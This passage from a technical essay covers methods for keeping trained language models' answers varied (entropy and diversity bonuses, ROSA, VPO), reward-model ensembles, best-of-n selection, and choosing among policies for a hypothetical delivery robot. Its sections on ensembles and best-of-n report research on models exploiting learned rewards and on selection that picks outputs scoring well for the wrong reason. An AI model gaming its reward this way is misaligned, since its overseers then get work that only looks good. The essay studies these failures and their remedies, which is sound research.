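The usual ways to keep a model's answers varied keep the original reward and add another term to it. An *entropy bonus* rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many answers, whatever they are. GX-Chen and colleagues object that the best policy then gives every possible answer some of the time, including terrible ones. Suppose answers A and B are right and score 1, answer C is wrong and scores 0, and entropy has the same weight as reward. The best policy gives C about 16% of the time. With a hundred wrong answers instead of one, it would be wrong about 95% of the time.

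A smaller weight fixes this but makes the policy very sensitive to small differences in reward. At a weight of 0.02, an answer that scores 1 is about 150 times as likely as one that scores 0.9.

An entropy bonus also doesn't account for how uncertain the reward is. Nishimori and colleagues compare an action that always gives a reward of 2 with one that gives 1 on average but might give much more. The policy with an entropy bonus depends only on the averages, so it stays the same however large the second action's possible reward is. Under their objective with two draws, the policy never takes the second action if its possible reward is at most 2. If the action gives a reward of 10 with probability 1/10, the policy takes it about 31% of the time.

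A *diversity bonus* needs a measure of how different two answers are. One version multiplies each answer's reward by its average distance from the other answers in the set. A policy that splits evenly between A and the wrong answer C then scores 0.25, while one that gives A 95% of the time and C otherwise scores about 0.05. During training, the model can therefore raise its score by giving more wrong answers, although an even split between A and B would score highest. Another version multiplies the set's average reward by its diversity, and GX-Chen and colleagues find that even the highest-scoring policy then gives some wrong answers.

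Adding the bonus instead of multiplying by it causes less distortion, but the weight still matters, as it did in Ghasemi and colleagues' objective. In the three-answer example, any weight strictly between 0 and 1 leads to an even split between A and B. At a weight of 2, the best policy gives C one time in six.

GX-Chen and colleagues also fault these bonuses for ranking some policies with low reward above others with higher reward, and they list correct ranking as an advantage of ROSA. But ROSA+Max can misrank policies in the same way. With two equally likely rewards and two draws, a policy that gives A and B 40% of the time each and C 20% scores 0.64, while one that always gives A scores 0.5, even though it is never wrong. That ranking makes sense if someone will select from the draws. ROSA+Max does have a narrower advantage in this setting, which is that moving probability from a right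 answer to a wrong one never raises its score.

An entropy bonus needs no extra information, and a diversity bonus needs a distance. ROSA needs a list of possible rewards, with probabilities.

### Opposed preferences and different lengths

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested ROSA on a case where averaging the rewards leaves nothing to learn. A small neural network read three integers and wrote five more. One reward function gave +1 if all five had the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, −1 if none did, and 0 otherwise. The other gave the opposite reward. The two always cancel, so neither standard training nor a multiplicative diversity bonus improved the network. With ROSA, a single answer satisfied a given reward function about half the time, and further samples soon included both kinds of answer.

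A more realistic test used Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, trained on 7,500 mathematics problems. Each of four equally likely reward functions accepted a correct answer only if its length fell within a particular range: up to 400 characters, 400 to 1,600, 1,600 to 4,000, or more than 4,000. Standard training produced answers mostly in the second range. ROSA produced answers in all four ranges and solved as many problems overall. Varying the length did not require sacrificing accuracy here, because the average of the four rewards is the same for a correct answer of any length.

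When asked to evaluate (1 + 2i)6 − 3i, the trained model gave two correct answers, one of 196 characters and one of 4,245. The four reward functions measured length, so the model varied the length of its answers. The idea was that a long answer could teach the reader more, but this one repeats the same short calculation several times between general remarks about complex numbers, so a user looking for a better explanation would have gained little from having the choice.

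### Panels of judges

Designers who don't trust a single learned reward model often use several. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine their scores: take the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The last two are pessimistic, lowering the reward where the reward models disagree to keep the trained model from exploiting an error that only one of them makes.

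ROSA instead treats the panel as a distribution over possible rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues gave each mathematics problem eight judges, each of which accepted one particular answer. Six, three or one of the judges accepted the correct answer, and the model was not told which. They compared ROSA with standard training on the average score, and with training on the lowest score or on the average minus the standard deviation. ROSA performed best with the faulty judges. It also did better on the 2025 AIME, a harder mathematics competition that was not used in training. Both results measure the share of problems for which at least one of several answers was correct, so they assume a selector that always picks a correct answer when there is one.

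The pessimistic rules were poorly suited to this experiment. They were designed to stop a model from exploiting judges that are too generous, but most of the errors here were judges rejecting correct work. If even one judge has the wrong answer, no answer satisfies all eight, so the lowest score is always zero and the model learns nothing. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gives the correct answer a reward of about 0.3 when six judges are right, but about −0.1 when three are right and −0.2 when only one is. In the last two cases, the correct answer scores worse than an answer every judge rejects, which gets zero.

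Some of that failure comes from the penalty's form. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single pessimistic formula,

effective reward = −β · log(average of e^(−r/β) over the judges),

which approaches the plain average when β is large and the lowest score when β is small. Subtracting a multiple of the variance approximates it. The exact formula can't rank an answer that three judges accept below one that none accepts. At β = 1, the accepted answer gets about 0.27 and the rejected one gets 0.

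*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead applies pessimism when choosing the best of several finished answers, and proves in simplified settings that this works better than picking the highest-scoring one. A model could therefore generate varied answers, with pessimism applied only when choosing among them.

Neither approach helps with an error that all the judges share. *Helping or Herding* (2023) examined several real cases of models exploiting learned rewards and found that ensembles did not prevent them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why no analysis of the scores alone can reveal a shared error. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores are identical to what they would be if long answers really were that much better. Partly shared errors also make averaging less effective. If the judges' errors have an average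 correlation of 0.5, averaging eight judges reduces the error only as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones.

ROSA's main limit for a planner with an incomplete objective is that all its rewards may leave out the same thing. If none of eight judges considers noise, for example, ROSA spreads its answers over eight rewards that all omit noise.

### Writing several answers in one response

A model can avoid duplicates if its earlier answers are in its context when it writes the next one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains language models to give several answers in a single response. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combines this format with a reward that has several components, such as one for each test a program must pass. The method, VPO, draws random weightings of the components, scores the best answer in the response under each weighting, and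 averages those scores.

They prove that the best set of answers has no duplicates and, if it is large enough, contains a best answer for every weighting. But it may leave out good compromises. If two answers score (1, 0) and (0, 1), a third that scores (0.49, 0.49) is never the best, because one of the others always gets at least 0.5. The delivery robot's policy D is a compromise that can be the best choice, but it beats both A and C only over a narrow range of weightings.

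The experiments trained models to write three answers per response on four tasks. In the maze task, gold lies near one corner and diamonds near another, with too few steps to reach both. MuSiQue questions require combining several paragraphs, EUREQA problems require finding five hidden names in a chain of clues, and ToolRL problems require correct calls to software tools. The table gives the average score of the best answer among 3 or 30 under one fixed weighting. "Best-of-k training" rewards a model for the best of several independent answers under that weighting alone.

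| Task | Answers | Untrained | Standard training | Best-of-k training | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 3 | 0.341 | 0.432 | 0.526 | 0.512 |
| Maze | 30 | 0.714 | 0.432 | 0.577 | 0.593 |
| MuSiQue | 3 | 0.310 | 0.711 | 0.757 | 0.742 |
| MuSiQue | 30 | 0.423 | 0.728 | 0.802 | 0.832 |
| EUREQA | 3 | 0.081 | 0.212 | 0.206 | 0.213 |
| EUREQA | 30 | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.279 |
| ToolRL | 3 | 0.112 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.897 |
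| ToolRL | 30 | 0.123 | 0.925 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

After standard training, extra answers helped very little, and in the maze they didn't help at all. VPO gained much more from them. But best-of-k training achieved most of the same gain on every task except EUREQA, without any variety in the reward. Each figure comes from a single training run. In the maze, 30 answers from the untrained model beat every trained model, so even VPO had lost some useful variety.

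VPO again did worse than standard training when the best answer was not selected from several. In a separate pair of runs on MuSiQue, a single answer scored about 0.66 after VPO and 0.74 after standard training, while the best of 30 scored 0.85 after VPO and 0.77 after standard training. Making the standard-trained model's answers more random did not close the gap at 30 answers. On UltraFeedback, a set of general prompts where the five reward components nearly always agreed, VPO was worse for a single answer (0.700 against 0.741) and no better for the best of 50.

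Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues assume that the final weighting is known, and use the other weightings to preserve useful partial ideas during training. One of their comparisons is still relevant to unknown weights, and it shows a small advantage for VPO. When they scored MuSiQue answers under random weightings, the best of three answers averaged 0.856 with VPO, 0.830 with standard training, and 0.850 with the strongest alternative, which was trained on three times as many responses.

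GX-Chen and colleagues point out that VPO's objective is a special case of theirs. They add that writing answers in sequence requires special prompts and long responses, and that VPO gives the whole response one score, so a poor answer shares the credit for a good one. In a later version of their paper, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues agree that crediting each answer separately would be a natural extension.

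Onoda, Parmas and Furuta (2026) do give separate credit in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*. Their image generator earns a reward for the best image of each kind on a fixed list, such as each category of perceived appearance, so covering a missing kind earns more than repeating one. Fairness scores rose by 0.22 to 0.36 on one image model and by 0.07 to 0.19 on another, with no loss of image quality. The designers still had to write the list, and they leave learning it from data to future work.

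### Plans with many steps

Most of these results treat an answer as a single action. For plans with many steps, *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when only the best of k runs is rewarded, the optimal policy sometimes has to use the run's history as well as its current state, even if the reward is known. A run that has gone badly so far will count only if it ends unusually well, so it may be worth taking a risk that a run that has gone well should avoid.

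Computing a nearly optimal policy of this kind still takes polynomial time, but learning one is k times as demanding as ordinary reinforcement learning. The linear program for finding a single best policy doesn't work here, because an occupancy measure determines the average reward across runs but not how much the reward varies between them, and the best of k runs depends on both.

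## Choosing from the set

Offering A and C together is worth 9 only if someone picks the right one. If flower beds matter and they pick A, the true value is 2. If noise matters and they pick C, it is 3. A wrong pick therefore averages 2.5, and if they pick correctly with probability q in either case, the average value of the set is

9q + 2.5(1 − q) = 2.5 + 6.5q.

The cautious single policy, D, is worth 6 and requires no choice. The set does better than D only when q is above 3.5/6.5 = 7/13, or about 0.54. Tossing a coin between A and C averages 5.75, less than D.

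This threshold is low because a wrong pick loses only slightly more, compared with D, than a right pick gains. Residents who are right 70% of the time already get 7.05. If a wrong pick were worth −20, they would have to be right about 90% of the time.

### Who or what can pick

The people who live with the robot are the obvious ones to choose from the set, since their judgement defines the true objective. A resident can pick C without explaining why, and can react to something nobody listed.

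The company could also measure the results of different policies before choosing one. Suppose it runs A for a week and C for a week, then checks the gardens and counts the complaints. The true value averages 5.75 during the trial, 0.25 less than under D. If the company then picks correctly, it gains 3 over D every week, so it makes up the trial's loss in little more than a day. This works only if the harm shows within the trial and can be undone.

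A second model can score the policies and pick the one with the highest score. It needs little compute and can examine thousands of policies, but its score may also omit something. If it measures only noise, it picks A every time, and the average value is 5.5.

### One answer and a new plan

The planner can also learn about the objective from the residents' choice. If they choose C over A, the flower beds matter to them, and the planner can add a penalty for damaging the beds and plan again. With only five policies it would find C again, but on an actual estate it might find a route that is quicker than C and also avoids the flower beds.

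As noted earlier, the best set to offer is also the best question to ask. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved this by comparing two values of a set:

- Its value as an offer is the average true value when people keep the member they pick.
- Its value as a question is the average true value when the planner hears the pick and then supplies the best policy given that answer.

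Using a set as a question is worth at least as much as using it as an offer, because the planner can always supply the policy that people picked. The set of A and D is worth 7.5 as an offer and 9 as a question, because with a question the planner supplies C to anyone who picks D.

The improvement step that turned A and D into A and C replaces each member with the policy the planner would supply after hearing that answer. Offering the new set is worth at least as much as asking about the old one, because people can always choose the policy the planner would have given them, and sometimes they can do better. So no set can be worth more as a question than the best set is as an offer, since replacing its members would then produce an offer better than the best one.

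The result requires that people pick the best member of the set, that the planner can offer any policy it could later supply, and that the planner's list of possible objectives includes the true one. It also covers only one question at a time. Over a series of questions, a different first set may be best. In their longer 2020 paper, Viappiani and Boutilier prove the same equivalence for planners that minimise worst-case regret.

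The planner learns nothing by asking for a choice from some sets. For example, A would be picked over B or E in either case, because it is better than both.

Viappiani and Boutilier tested their methods on simulated users with random preferences. In one test, the system repeatedly showed three flats from a list of 187 and updated its model of the user's preferences after each pick. When it chose the flats to keep worst-case regret low, it was recommending the user's true favourite after about 25 picks, and could prove this after about 35. With five flats at a time, these figures fell to about 10 and 20. For the first 35 rounds, showing the three flats that were best individually reduced worst-case regret no faster than showing random ones.

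### When people make mistakes

The 2020 paper models mistakes in two ways. In the simpler one, people pick each wrong option with the same small probability, however bad it is. The best offer is still the best question, provided the planner may use fewer options than the maximum. But adding an option can now lower a set's value. The table shows how this affects the delivery robot's sets when each wrong option has a 10% chance of being picked.

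| Policies shown | Average value, no mistakes | Average value, 10% for each wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 9 | 8.35 |
| A, C and D | 9 | 8.05 |
| A, C and E | 9 | 7.25 |
| All five | 9 | 6.59 |

With all five on show, the residents pick correctly only 60% of the time, and the set is barely better than D alone.

The second model makes costly mistakes rarer. People pick each option with a probability proportional to e^(γ · true value), where a larger γ means more reliable choices. Compared with perfect choices, mistakes then cost at most

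(1/γ) · W((k − 1)/e),

where k is the number of options and W(y) is the number w for which w · eʷ = y. This is about 0.28/γ for two options, 0.46/γ for three and 1.10/γ for ten. The best offer's value is within this amount of the best question's. At γ = 0.1, residents choosing between A and C are right about two-thirds of the time. The limit on their loss is 2.8 and the actual loss is 2.2, so the set is worth 6.8, still more than D.

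In the tests with this kind of mistake, the system showed three flats at a time and found the best of the 187 in about five rounds when mistakes were rare and about 12 when they were common. On a harder list of 506 houses, it occasionally got stuck on a worse house when mistakes were frequent. The value of a set of flats peaked at eight options and then slowly fell. Simulated users don't get tired or skim, so eight is probably too many for real people. Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that people can fully inspect a large set of plans.

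The second model is reassuring only if people can tell how much a wrong choice would matter. A resident choosing from a street map can't hear the robot, so they are as likely to miss a difference of 6 units in noise as a difference of 0.1, and mistakes don't become rarer as they become more serious.

### Options that people never considered

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they notice. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

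The same mistake can reverse the meaning of an answer about the delivery robot. Suppose the residents care about noise, but an outdated leaflet offers them only C and D. They pick D, the quieter option. The planner's records list the options as A and D. Anyone who cared about noise would have picked A from that pair, so the planner infers that flower beds matter, with 95% probability under the second model of mistakes and γ = 1. It then switches to C, the noisiest of the five policies.

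In simulations on small grid maps, Freedman and colleagues found by far the most harm in this pattern, where people had an option the robot didn't know about and lacked the best option it thought they had. Average regret was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's assumed options included all the real ones plus a better one. The median was zero in both cases, so a few large losses account for the high average. The researchers mostly drew the options at random, so these figures don't show how often real people overlook things.

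One suggestion is to assume that people had a large range of options. If the planner assumes that the residents could choose among A, C and D, their choice of D no longer favours either explanation. C and D then both average 6, and the planner can stay with the cautious one. But this assumption also weakens answers that would have been informative. If residents who care about flower beds choose D after seeing only A and D, the planner could be 95% sure of their reason, but only 50% sure if it assumes that they also saw C. Recording which options people looked at avoids both problems.

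### Harm that appears later

Suppose A damages bulbs that will not flower until spring, and the residents choose in January after trying each policy for a week. They see no damage and pick A, even if flower beds matter to them. The average value is 5.5, the same as if they had no choice. Their choice also misleads the planner by suggesting that flower beds don't matter.

Asking more residents in January doesn't help, because they all make the same mistake. The company could use D until spring, or check for an earlier sign such as wheel marks in the soil. An early sign is also incomplete, though, because it can miss other kinds of damage.

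### Picking the highest score is also optimisation

In *best-of-n selection*, a program generates n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The program adjusts nothing, but it still searches for a high score, so more candidates give it more chances to find one that scores well for the wrong reason.

Suppose the score is exactly right for 99% of candidates, whose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 1% have a true value of 0, but they have a flaw that gives them the highest scores.

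| Candidates | Chance that none is flawed | Average true value of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.82 |
| 30 | 74% | 0.72 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.36 |

With 100 candidates, the pick is worse on average than a single random candidate.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, studied this with a simulated robot arm. A model proposed up to 75 short movements at a time. A checker predicted the result of each and picked the movement with the best predicted result. The researchers made the checker inaccurate, for instance by adding errors of around 10 centimetres to its predictions of where objects would be. The table gives the results over 60 tasks.

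| Selection | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| One movement, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, inaccurate checkers | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, perfect checker | 49.8% | 4.5% |

More candidates still helped on average, but the inaccurate checkers achieved only about a fifth of the possible reduction in violations. On some tasks, more candidates increased violations. When the arm had to place a banana, the share of runs with violations rose from 40% with five candidates to 80% with 50. Each figure comes from only ten runs, and the researchers highlighted this task because it showed the problem.

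Rejecting every movement that the checker predicted to be unsafe did not solve the problem. In one comparison, the number of unsafe movements that passed this filter and were selected rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. The checker had predicted that these movements were safe, so no rule based on its predictions could have removed them.

With language models too, using a learned reward to choose from more answers can lead to worse choices. *From Curiosity to Caution* reports that accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% when the number of answers to choose from rose to 512. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which the reward was trained on preference data with 25% of the labels wrong, and quality fell once there were more than 16 candidates.

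### Remedies for best-of-n selection

The simplest remedy is to use fewer candidates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces HedgeTune, a method for finding the right number. It needs a sample of answers that have both the score used for selection and a trusted score, perhaps from a slower, more accurate judge. The paper argues that the true value has at most one turning point as the number of candidates grows. This holds if quality rises with the score and then falls, but if quality goes up and down repeatedly among the highest scores, there can be several turning points. Checking a range of numbers is therefore better than stopping at the first peak.

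Another remedy is to pick a candidate at random, giving higher-scoring candidates a higher probability. With one type of inaccurate checker, this raised the robot arm's safe completions from 47.8% to 52.2% and cut violations from 9.5% to 7.2%. However, Khattar and colleagues found that the best amount of randomness depended on the type of error, which designers may not know. Changing the relative weights of safety and progress helped in some tasks and hurt in others.

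A pessimistic rule lowers the score of unusual candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the network predicts poorly, the answer is probably unlike those on which the reward is reliable, so the method subtracts a penalty. Accuracy when choosing from 512 answers rose from 71.5% to 81.1%. On harder, unfamiliar problems, it rose from 1.7% to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward and picking the most typical answer gave 22.1%.

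Penalizing unusual plans conflicts with the purpose of a varied set. If most candidate routes cross the gardens, the penalty counts against the one that avoids them. Such a penalty makes more sense for screening out broken plans than for choosing among sound ones.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that a different pessimistic rule does not get worse as the number of candidates grows. They also prove a minimum worst-case loss for every selection rule. If the ideal answer appears once in 16 attempts and the score's typical error is 0.1, any rule loses at least ¼ · √(16 × 0.1²) = 0.1 in the worst case, compared with always giving the ideal answer. Only a better score or a better source of candidates can reduce this loss.

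A short menu still has the problem if a program chose the three policies on it from thousands by score. The residents can reject a bad policy, but they can't pick a good one that the program removed.

### A procedure for the delivery robot

1. Start with A and C, the best policies for the two listed omissions, and consider adding D. If each wrong option has a 10% chance, D lowers the average by 0.3 when the list is complete. But if the residents really care about privacy, as in the camera example, adding D raises the average by 3.2. It is worth including if the chance of such an omission is above about 9%. Further policies should meet the same test, and three or four will usually be enough.

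2. Show the residents what each policy does, including things that are not on the list. A map with times, a sound recording from a bedroom window and photographs of the ground after a trial are more useful than a score. Change the order between residents and record what each one looked at. Include "none of these", since some residents may not want a robot at all.

3. Ask for a reason after the pick, then plan again. If the residents pick D from A, C and D, neither flower beds nor noise alone explains it. Freedman and colleagues recommend returning to a safe policy when a choice seems impossible under the planner's assumptions. Here the residents have just picked one, so the robot can use D while the designers find out what is missing.

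4. Ask again if the answers conflict, if the new plan behaves differently from the one the residents chose, or if a new season could reveal new harm. At q = 0.7, one answer gives an average of 7.05. A second independent answer raises this only to 7.16, because when the two disagree the odds are even again and the planner can do no better than D. Following the majority of three gives 7.60. The answers should come from different residents or follow new trials, since repeating a question tends to repeat the mistake. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that further rounds are expensive when each plan takes a long time to compute.

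5. Use D if q is probably below 0.54, if nobody answers, or if the harm from a wrong pick would be permanent. The company can estimate q from how often independent answers agree. At q = 0.7 they agree 58% of the time, and at the break-even point only just over half the time. A shared blind spot also produces agreement, so this check can't detect damage that nobody has seen yet. D is also a sensible choice if the residents disagree because they want different things, since it serves both groups equally well.
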